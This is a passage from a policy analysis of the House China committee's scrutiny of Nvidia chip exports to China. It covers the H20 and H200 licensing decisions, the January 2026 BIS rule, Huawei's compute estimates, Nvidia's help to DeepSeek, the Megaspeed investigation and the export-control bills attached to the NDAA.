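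The 10 percent cap might leave no room for sales. In December Moolenaar put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent, so China would reach the cap at 7.5 percent of the world total. Epoch AI, the research group whose data he cited, put China's share at about 15 percent. On those numbers BIS would have to refuse every license, even for modest chips, until American computing power had roughly doubled relative to China's.

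### Export controls in a trade deal

The committee's Democrats objected to the H20 reversal on different grounds. On July 27, Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, wrote to Lutnick about the use of controls as "a bargaining chip" in trade talks (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2025). They quoted his remark that the administration had put the chips in the trade deal "with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of the H20 controls as a "negotiating chip".

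Kessler had testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on June 12 that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy, and that he had not approved any to gain leverage over tariffs. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks argued that the administration had misled the public either in April, when it called the H20 dangerous, or in July, when Bessent said Huawei already had an equivalent. They also warned that allies would be less willing to adopt costly controls if Washington might trade away its own.

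A government can sincerely believe a chip is dangerous and still sell it in exchange for something it values more, such as a supply of rare earths. But it should then explain what the chips would add to China's military strength and why the trade was worth it. Moolenaar, who was trying to persuade a president of his own party, asked for the reasons without making the accusation.

### The H200 and total compute

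On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has about 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance and faster memory than the H100. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress judged the H200 good enough for frontier training throughout 2026.

The White House reportedly acted partly because Huawei seemed to be catching up. Officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and they expected that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Moolenaar disputed both points in a December 12 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). Huawei's system uses 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72, more than five times as many. That would work for a company with plenty of chips, but Moolenaar argued that China has too few, and that total compute matters more than the speed of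 any one system.

Moolenaar also wrote that the 910C "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". TechInsights had found components from Samsung and SK Hynix inside it, as well as the TSMC chips that Huawei had obtained through a front company. Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all", now that the TSMC route was closed. The finding about the components is solid, but it does not show that China's own factories made none of the processors. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire thought it possible that all of them came from TSMC but did not settle on a number. Huawei could also keep making 910Cs for a while from its stockpile. The Institute for Progress had estimated in April that Huawei held enough parts for about a million.

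McGuire's forecasts support Moolenaar's main point. He multiplied each company's expected chip output by the total processing performance (TPP) of its chips, using the high end of public estimates for Huawei. He found that Huawei's total would be less than 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 1 percent by 2027. If Huawei made twice as many chips, the figures would be 5 percent in 2025 and 2 percent by 2027. According to Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chips would have a lower TPP than its 910C.

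The estimates from 2026 are similar. In a Hudson Institute piece, David Feith noted that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 of 2022. The Institute for Progress put China's annual output at the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 Nvidia chips of the H100 and H200 generation. A 910C has about 60 percent of the performance of an H100, so even the top of that range is only about a million 910Cs. Nobody outside China has an exact count, but the White House's "few million" looks much too high.

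### The January 2026 rule

BIS carried out Trump's decision on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, qualifies easily. BIS attached several conditions:

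- The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received of that product.
- The exporter certifies that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- No military user may have the chips or reach them over a network, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.
- An independent American lab tests samples of every shipment in the United States.

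Chinese companies' data centers in other countries still faced a presumption of denial. BIS counts American shipments from a product's launch, so the cap grows as Americans buy more. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that the rule could allow up to a million chips, or about four times as much compute as China could produce that year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* put the cap at 900,000, or about two years of Chinese production. The two comparisons differ mostly because Chinese output is uncertain. Both caps are far below the three million H200s that McGuire had imagined China buying in 2026. He did not expect China to produce the equivalent in a year until 2028 or 2029.

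Moolenaar praised the protection for American buyers but argued that Nvidia might be unable to satisfy it. His January 14 letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) cited reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Making more would require HBM3E, a scarce type of memory that Nvidia also uses in its best chips for American customers. If BIS applied the certification strictly, it could probably approve little beyond the existing stock until the shortage ended.

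### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argued for years that Nvidia should compete in China. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, which makes it hard to switch to Huawei. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets their money and help in improving its products.

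This only works if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips, and it mostly hasn't. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted the imports to reduce its reliance on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. That would be at most 200,000 chips, even at the roughly $12,000 each that the Institute for Progress estimated for the much weaker H20. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China and gave no reason.

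These events weaken Nvidia's argument, since Beijing pursued self-sufficiency even when the chips were available. They are also awkward for the committee, because far fewer American chips reached Chinese data centers than Moolenaar had feared. McGuire had dismissed an earlier Chinese refusal of H20s as almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That explanation is harder to believe for the H200, a much better chip that Beijing held back from Chinese companies while they were short of compute.

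Critics of the controls also say that they speed up Chinese chipmaking. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites work by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies on export controls that backfired. A ban on Nvidia's chips surely gives Huawei customers, but Huawei is limited by manufacturing and already has more demand than it can meet. SMIC, its main Chinese supplier, cannot get the best chipmaking tools and has to use an older process. The case for banning chips therefore depends heavily on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. If China got around those controls, the extra customers would help Huawei a great deal.

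### How far does compute decide the matter?

More efficient training lets a developer build the same model with fewer or weaker chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such adaptation, together with weak enforcement and a growing grey market, has already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Moolenaar's own evidence supports this argument. According to MeriTalk, he wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get frontier results out of the slowed-down H800.

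American companies can use efficient methods too, though, and they have more chips. McGuire notes that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint. Efficient methods reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability, so China will reach it eventually, and the controls can only delay that.

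So far the delay is short. China produces a few percent as much compute as Nvidia, yet its best models are only some months behind the leading American ones. Imports, stockpiles, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and good engineering explain part of this. The shortage may limit how many people and companies a Chinese developer can serve more than it limits how good its best model is.

Whether a lead of some months is worth the cost depends on how AI develops. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts". But according to Brookings, he and Tal Feldman also wrote in January 2026 that many choices about chip controls depend on whether AI is about to accelerate toward superintelligence or level off. A short lead could be decisive if AI accelerates, but if it levels off, China catches up anyway and the lead hardly seems worth Nvidia's lost sales.

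### From Chinese AI to the PLA

In his August 2025 letter, Moolenaar described a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, fine-tuned for the PLA on American chips, as a "feasible option" for Chinese arms sales. He also imagined Iran buying drone swarms that use Chinese AI to navigate and choose targets. These dangers are plausible, but he didn't estimate how much more likely American chips would make them. A month earlier, he had asked the Commerce Department how much diverted H20 chips might improve the PLA's AI, which suggests that the committee didn't know.

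The chip shortage probably affects the PLA less than anyone else in China. Running a model for military planning or drones takes few chips by the AI industry's standards, and even Huawei's limited output is in the hundreds of thousands a year. Beijing could give the PLA priority for those chips. The argument from the shortage is therefore weaker for the PLA than for Chinese AI companies.

American chips could still help the PLA indirectly, by helping those companies build better models. The January rule keeps military users away from the chips, but once a company publishes a model's weights, the PLA can download them. A company that rents out its H200s may not share weights trained on them with users the license doesn't name unless BIS agrees, which would seem to rule out publishing them. But this condition is aimed at companies that rent out compute, not those that keep their chips for their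 own use, and BIS would have trouble proving which chips trained a particular model.

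## What have its investigations of Nvidia found, and how has it used them to seek new law?

The committee has investigated Nvidia three times in search of firmer evidence. Its best-documented finding is that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, on a type of chip that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. The committee has not shown that Nvidia knowingly sold restricted chips into China. But the investigations have helped the committee politically, and House and Senate leaders have agreed to put three export-control bills in the NDAA.

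### How many restricted chips did DeepSeek have?

The committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on April 16, 2025. In a letter to Lutnick the following January, Moolenaar summarized the charges that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China over infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company, shapes its answers to suit the Party, and steals from American AI companies. The only charge about export controls was that DeepSeek runs on Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

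The committee put the number of restricted chips in the tens of thousands, relying on outside estimates rather than DeepSeek's purchase records. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's instructions on what it could sell and where.

The word "restricted" may make the number sound worse than it is. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China until 2022, the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. A data center full of H20s would therefore have counted as running on restricted chips even if Nvidia had shipped every one legally. An H100 would be harder to explain because exporters have needed a license for it since the 2022 rule, though DeepSeek could have rented some abroad. The total shows that DeepSeek depends on American hardware, but to show smuggling, the committee would have to know which chips DeepSeek had, and when and where it got them.

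### What did Nvidia's engineers do for DeepSeek?

Moolenaar had better evidence for his letter of January 28, 2026, because Nvidia had given the committee internal documents at its request. He wrote that Nvidia's technology development staff helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal Nvidia report that DeepSeek needed only 2.788 million H800 hours to train its V3 model. That is equivalent to running 2,000 chips for about 58 days.

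This kind of co-design can offset much of the effect of the H800's slow links. Engineers can arrange the calculation so that the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while computing. Moolenaar concluded that Nvidia had undermined the bottleneck the controls were supposed to create.

Moolenaar may have overestimated Nvidia's share of the credit. The phrase about co-design and the figure of 2.788 million hours both appear in the technical report that DeepSeek published in December 2024, so Nvidia's staff may have been repeating DeepSeek's description of its own work. He called Nvidia's support "extensive", but he did not describe a technique that Nvidia contributed or estimate how many hours it saved.

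We learn less about the controls from his other examples. Nvidia proposed to offer DeepSeek's model in a ready-made package for business customers, and Nvidia's engineers used DeepSeek's R1 to write some of the low-level code that language models run on.

Nvidia's help was probably legal. Moolenaar did not name a rule that Nvidia broke, and he acknowledged that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time. A company that bought H800s before late 2023 could keep using them afterwards. American rules do forbid companies to service goods they know were exported unlawfully, but Moolenaar offered no evidence that Nvidia had knowingly done this.

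Nvidia also seems to have had no way of knowing about military use. Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek "appeared to be exactly what it claimed: a civilian AI research lab" and that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. The earliest report of PLA use that he cited dates from March 2025, after DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1.

### Does the PLA use DeepSeek?

The evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models comes from outside researchers, not from Nvidia's files. Moolenaar cited an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, based on Chinese military procurement records. He also cited a report on non-combat duties by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington group. According to these sources, the PLA uses the models in military hospitals and in offices that plan for mobilization, and is testing them for command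 and intelligence. Chinese police are reportedly building them into surveillance systems.

This makes it quite likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models. It doesn't show that DeepSeek built them for the PLA, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone can download them. When the committee released the letter, it stated that DeepSeek had used Nvidia products which the PLA then procured, but the letter describes the PLA adopting DeepSeek's models, not buying Nvidia's chips.

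Nvidia said its purpose was to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products. Huang had said in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about the Chinese military using American chips. Moolenaar replied that Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion removes the separation between civilian and military development, and that Chinese law requires every company to cooperate with state intelligence. He argued that if Nvidia could not tell what DeepSeek would become, it could not honestly certify that buyers of its H200s would keep the chips from the military.

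That is a good objection to relying on certificates. But if no seller can tell a civilian customer from a military one in China, no set of conditions would be enough, and the logical policy is a ban. Moolenaar came close to accepting this when he asked Commerce to enforce the H200 rule rigorously even if doing so "effectively prevents H200 exports", as MeriTalk also reported.

Moolenaar also asked Commerce to propose rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. The security company CrowdStrike had run R1 on its own computers and found that the model was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Party, though it could not establish why.

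### What is Megaspeed accused of?

In 2024 BIS opened an inquiry into whether Megaspeed, the Singapore data-center company, had shipped advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, which it and the Commerce Department confirmed in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. Prosecutors had announced no charges by December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore has also been investigating.

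To win a conviction, prosecutors would have to show that somebody moved the hardware or misled the seller about who was getting it. Proof that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips would not be enough, because until the remote-access rule of November 2026, exporters could generally ship advanced chips to Singapore and Malaysia without a license, and Chinese customers could legally rent them there.

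The committee came to the case late, in early November, when Moolenaar wrote to Jensen Huang with Brian Mast, who chairs House Foreign Affairs, and Rick Crawford, who chairs House Intelligence. They asked about his dealings with Alice Huang, then known publicly as a Megaspeed executive. The two are not related but had an affair, and American intelligence agencies suspect her of working for China, which China denies. The relationship matters for export compliance because Nvidia's staff had to police a customer with a personal connection to their chief executive. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned and returned to the job 11 days later.

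The three chairmen wrote again on November 12, this time also to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and to Kessler at BIS. Huang and Teter gave interviews under oath on December 1 and 2. The Democratic ranking members also attended. The two House committees have since released both transcripts.

### What did Huang and Teter say under oath?

Their accounts conflict on some points that matter for compliance, as the quotations in Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) make clear:

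| Question | Huang | Teter |
|---|---|---|
| When did Huang learn that Nvidia had blocked sales to Megaspeed? | "quite a bit later" | "right away" |
| Who is responsible for export compliance? | Teter had "ultimate control" | "team and companywide effort" |
| Did Megaspeed divert chips? | Not to the best of his knowledge | Could not rule out small-scale or later diversion |

Teter testified that he ordered the block in October 2025, after Nvidia's inspectors visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia. Megaspeed told them they couldn't open crates because the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection. The Justice and Commerce departments have dated the block to June. Teter said that, as far as he knew, neither department had checked the date with Nvidia. If October is right, Nvidia left a suspected smuggler off its no-sell list four months longer than the government has claimed.

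Jensen Huang must have known of the suspicions before the block, whoever is right about the later conversation. He had attended a 2025 meeting about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang with her, a Megaspeed lawyer and two senior Nvidia executives. Teter learned of the meeting by email and thought the executives wanted him to find out what was going on, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He spoke to Alice Huang and the lawyer, then to Kessler, who sent him to the enforcement staff. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

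Republicans on the Foreign Affairs Committee asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this inquiry as a favor to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility". He was guessing at Jensen Huang's motive, and he admitted to "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement. Nothing in his testimony suggests that the enforcement staff gave him anything useful.

The more damaging testimony is about routine checks. Nvidia had not physically verified every chip at Megaspeed. Teter said that in 2025 he might not have treated failing to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer and faster generation, as a sign of smuggling. He also said Nvidia may not have told its equipment manufacturers about the block. These manufacturers build the chips into servers and distribute them in Southeast Asia, so a customer Nvidia refused to supply might still have bought from them.

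Huang told the committees, "I don't dispute that there is smuggling", but said that Nvidia's investigations and site visits had not substantiated the claims about Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would send them to China. He didn't know how many chips Megaspeed had bought.

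Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The chairmen accused him of "willful blindness to his role in our national security". Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them in export law, so the phrase could matter a great deal in court. But the chairmen were making a political judgment, and a poor memory in December 2026 is weak evidence of what Huang knew in 2025.

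In his statement on Teter's interview, published by the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar went further than the evidence by referring to "the Alice Huang smuggling ring" as if its existence were settled. The transcripts show weak checks and conflicting accounts at Nvidia, but not that Megaspeed smuggled chips or that Nvidia helped it.

### Why turn to legislation?

Teter's testimony also gave the committee a reason to trust Commerce less. He said that in early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu. He then combined the companies' edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies.

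The Republicans on Foreign Affairs described this as Chinese military companies helping to write American security conditions. Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, and Teter's account doesn't establish that BIS accepted any of the edits. But the conditions were supposed to restrain these companies, and Nvidia, the seller, was speaking for them. Teter confirmed that the companies had also asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries that the press had described as Chinese front companies. When asked about reports that the two might be fronts for smuggling, he questioned whether diversion within China mattered. It would matter under the January rule, which keeps the chips from military users.

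For three years, the committee had asked Commerce to tighten rules that Commerce could also loosen, as it did with the H20 and the H200. A statute would be harder to reverse. On November 12, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), the chairmen called the affair "a prime example" of why Congress should put four bills in the NDAA: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Moolenaar has repeated the demand after each interview.

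### What would the bills do?

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three main bills as negotiators had shaped them by early December:

- AI OVERWATCH Act: bans sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and addresses remote access.
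- Chip Security Act: directs Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- MATCH Act: restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and gives allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

The first bill would have less immediate effect than its name suggests. Nvidia's full Blackwell chips are already too powerful for the case-by-case review that BIS opened in January, so exporters face a presumption of denial. The bill would prevent the administration from changing that policy for 18 months. H200 sales could continue, subject to the 30-day window.

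The Chip Security Act relates most closely to Megaspeed. If Nvidia's chips had reported their location, the company's inspectors would have relied less on opening crates in Malaysia. But location tracking would not reveal who was using a chip over a network, and it would not have stopped Nvidia's engineers from advising DeepSeek.

The Nvidia investigations offer almost no support for the MATCH Act. The case for the act rests on the shortage of good chipmaking tools at SMIC and other Chinese factories, which Megaspeed has nothing to do with. The chairmen were using a scandal about one company to promote a package they already wanted.

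### Who opposes them?

Nvidia has been the most important opponent. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House backing, to remove an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to strip or soften the new provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Their obvious commercial interest doesn't make their argument about keeping Chinese customers on American technology wrong.

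Nvidia's position has since shifted, at least on smuggling. On November 30 it announced that cloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track its processors for government audits. Moolenaar said after the December 1 interview that Huang had dropped his claim that smuggling was "fake news" and was "moderating his opposition" to anti-smuggling legislation (according to the Select Committee on the CCP). But Huang also testified that selling Blackwell chips to China, which the AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid, would be good for America. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who leads that bill in the Senate, was openly skeptical at the Banking Committee's hearing and said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill.

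ASML has the most to lose from the MATCH Act, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools there, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. Beijing has denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the United States, the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt asked for a defense bill without them and warned of harm to the American AI chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

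### Where do they stand?

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the three measures in the 2027 NDAA. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs Senate Banking, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. The White House had not publicly backed the bills by then. To veto them, Trump would have to reject the whole defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he may have no choice but to bargain.

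Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures in remarks his office released on December 6. He claimed that over 60 percent of Americans oppose sending the best chips to China. In the survey he cited, 57 percent favored strict limits on such sales and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The higher figure, 64 percent, came from a broader question about whether trade policy should put military security ahead of sales. On December 7, Scott said the three bills could be attached to the next legislation that Congress passes and the president signs, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).
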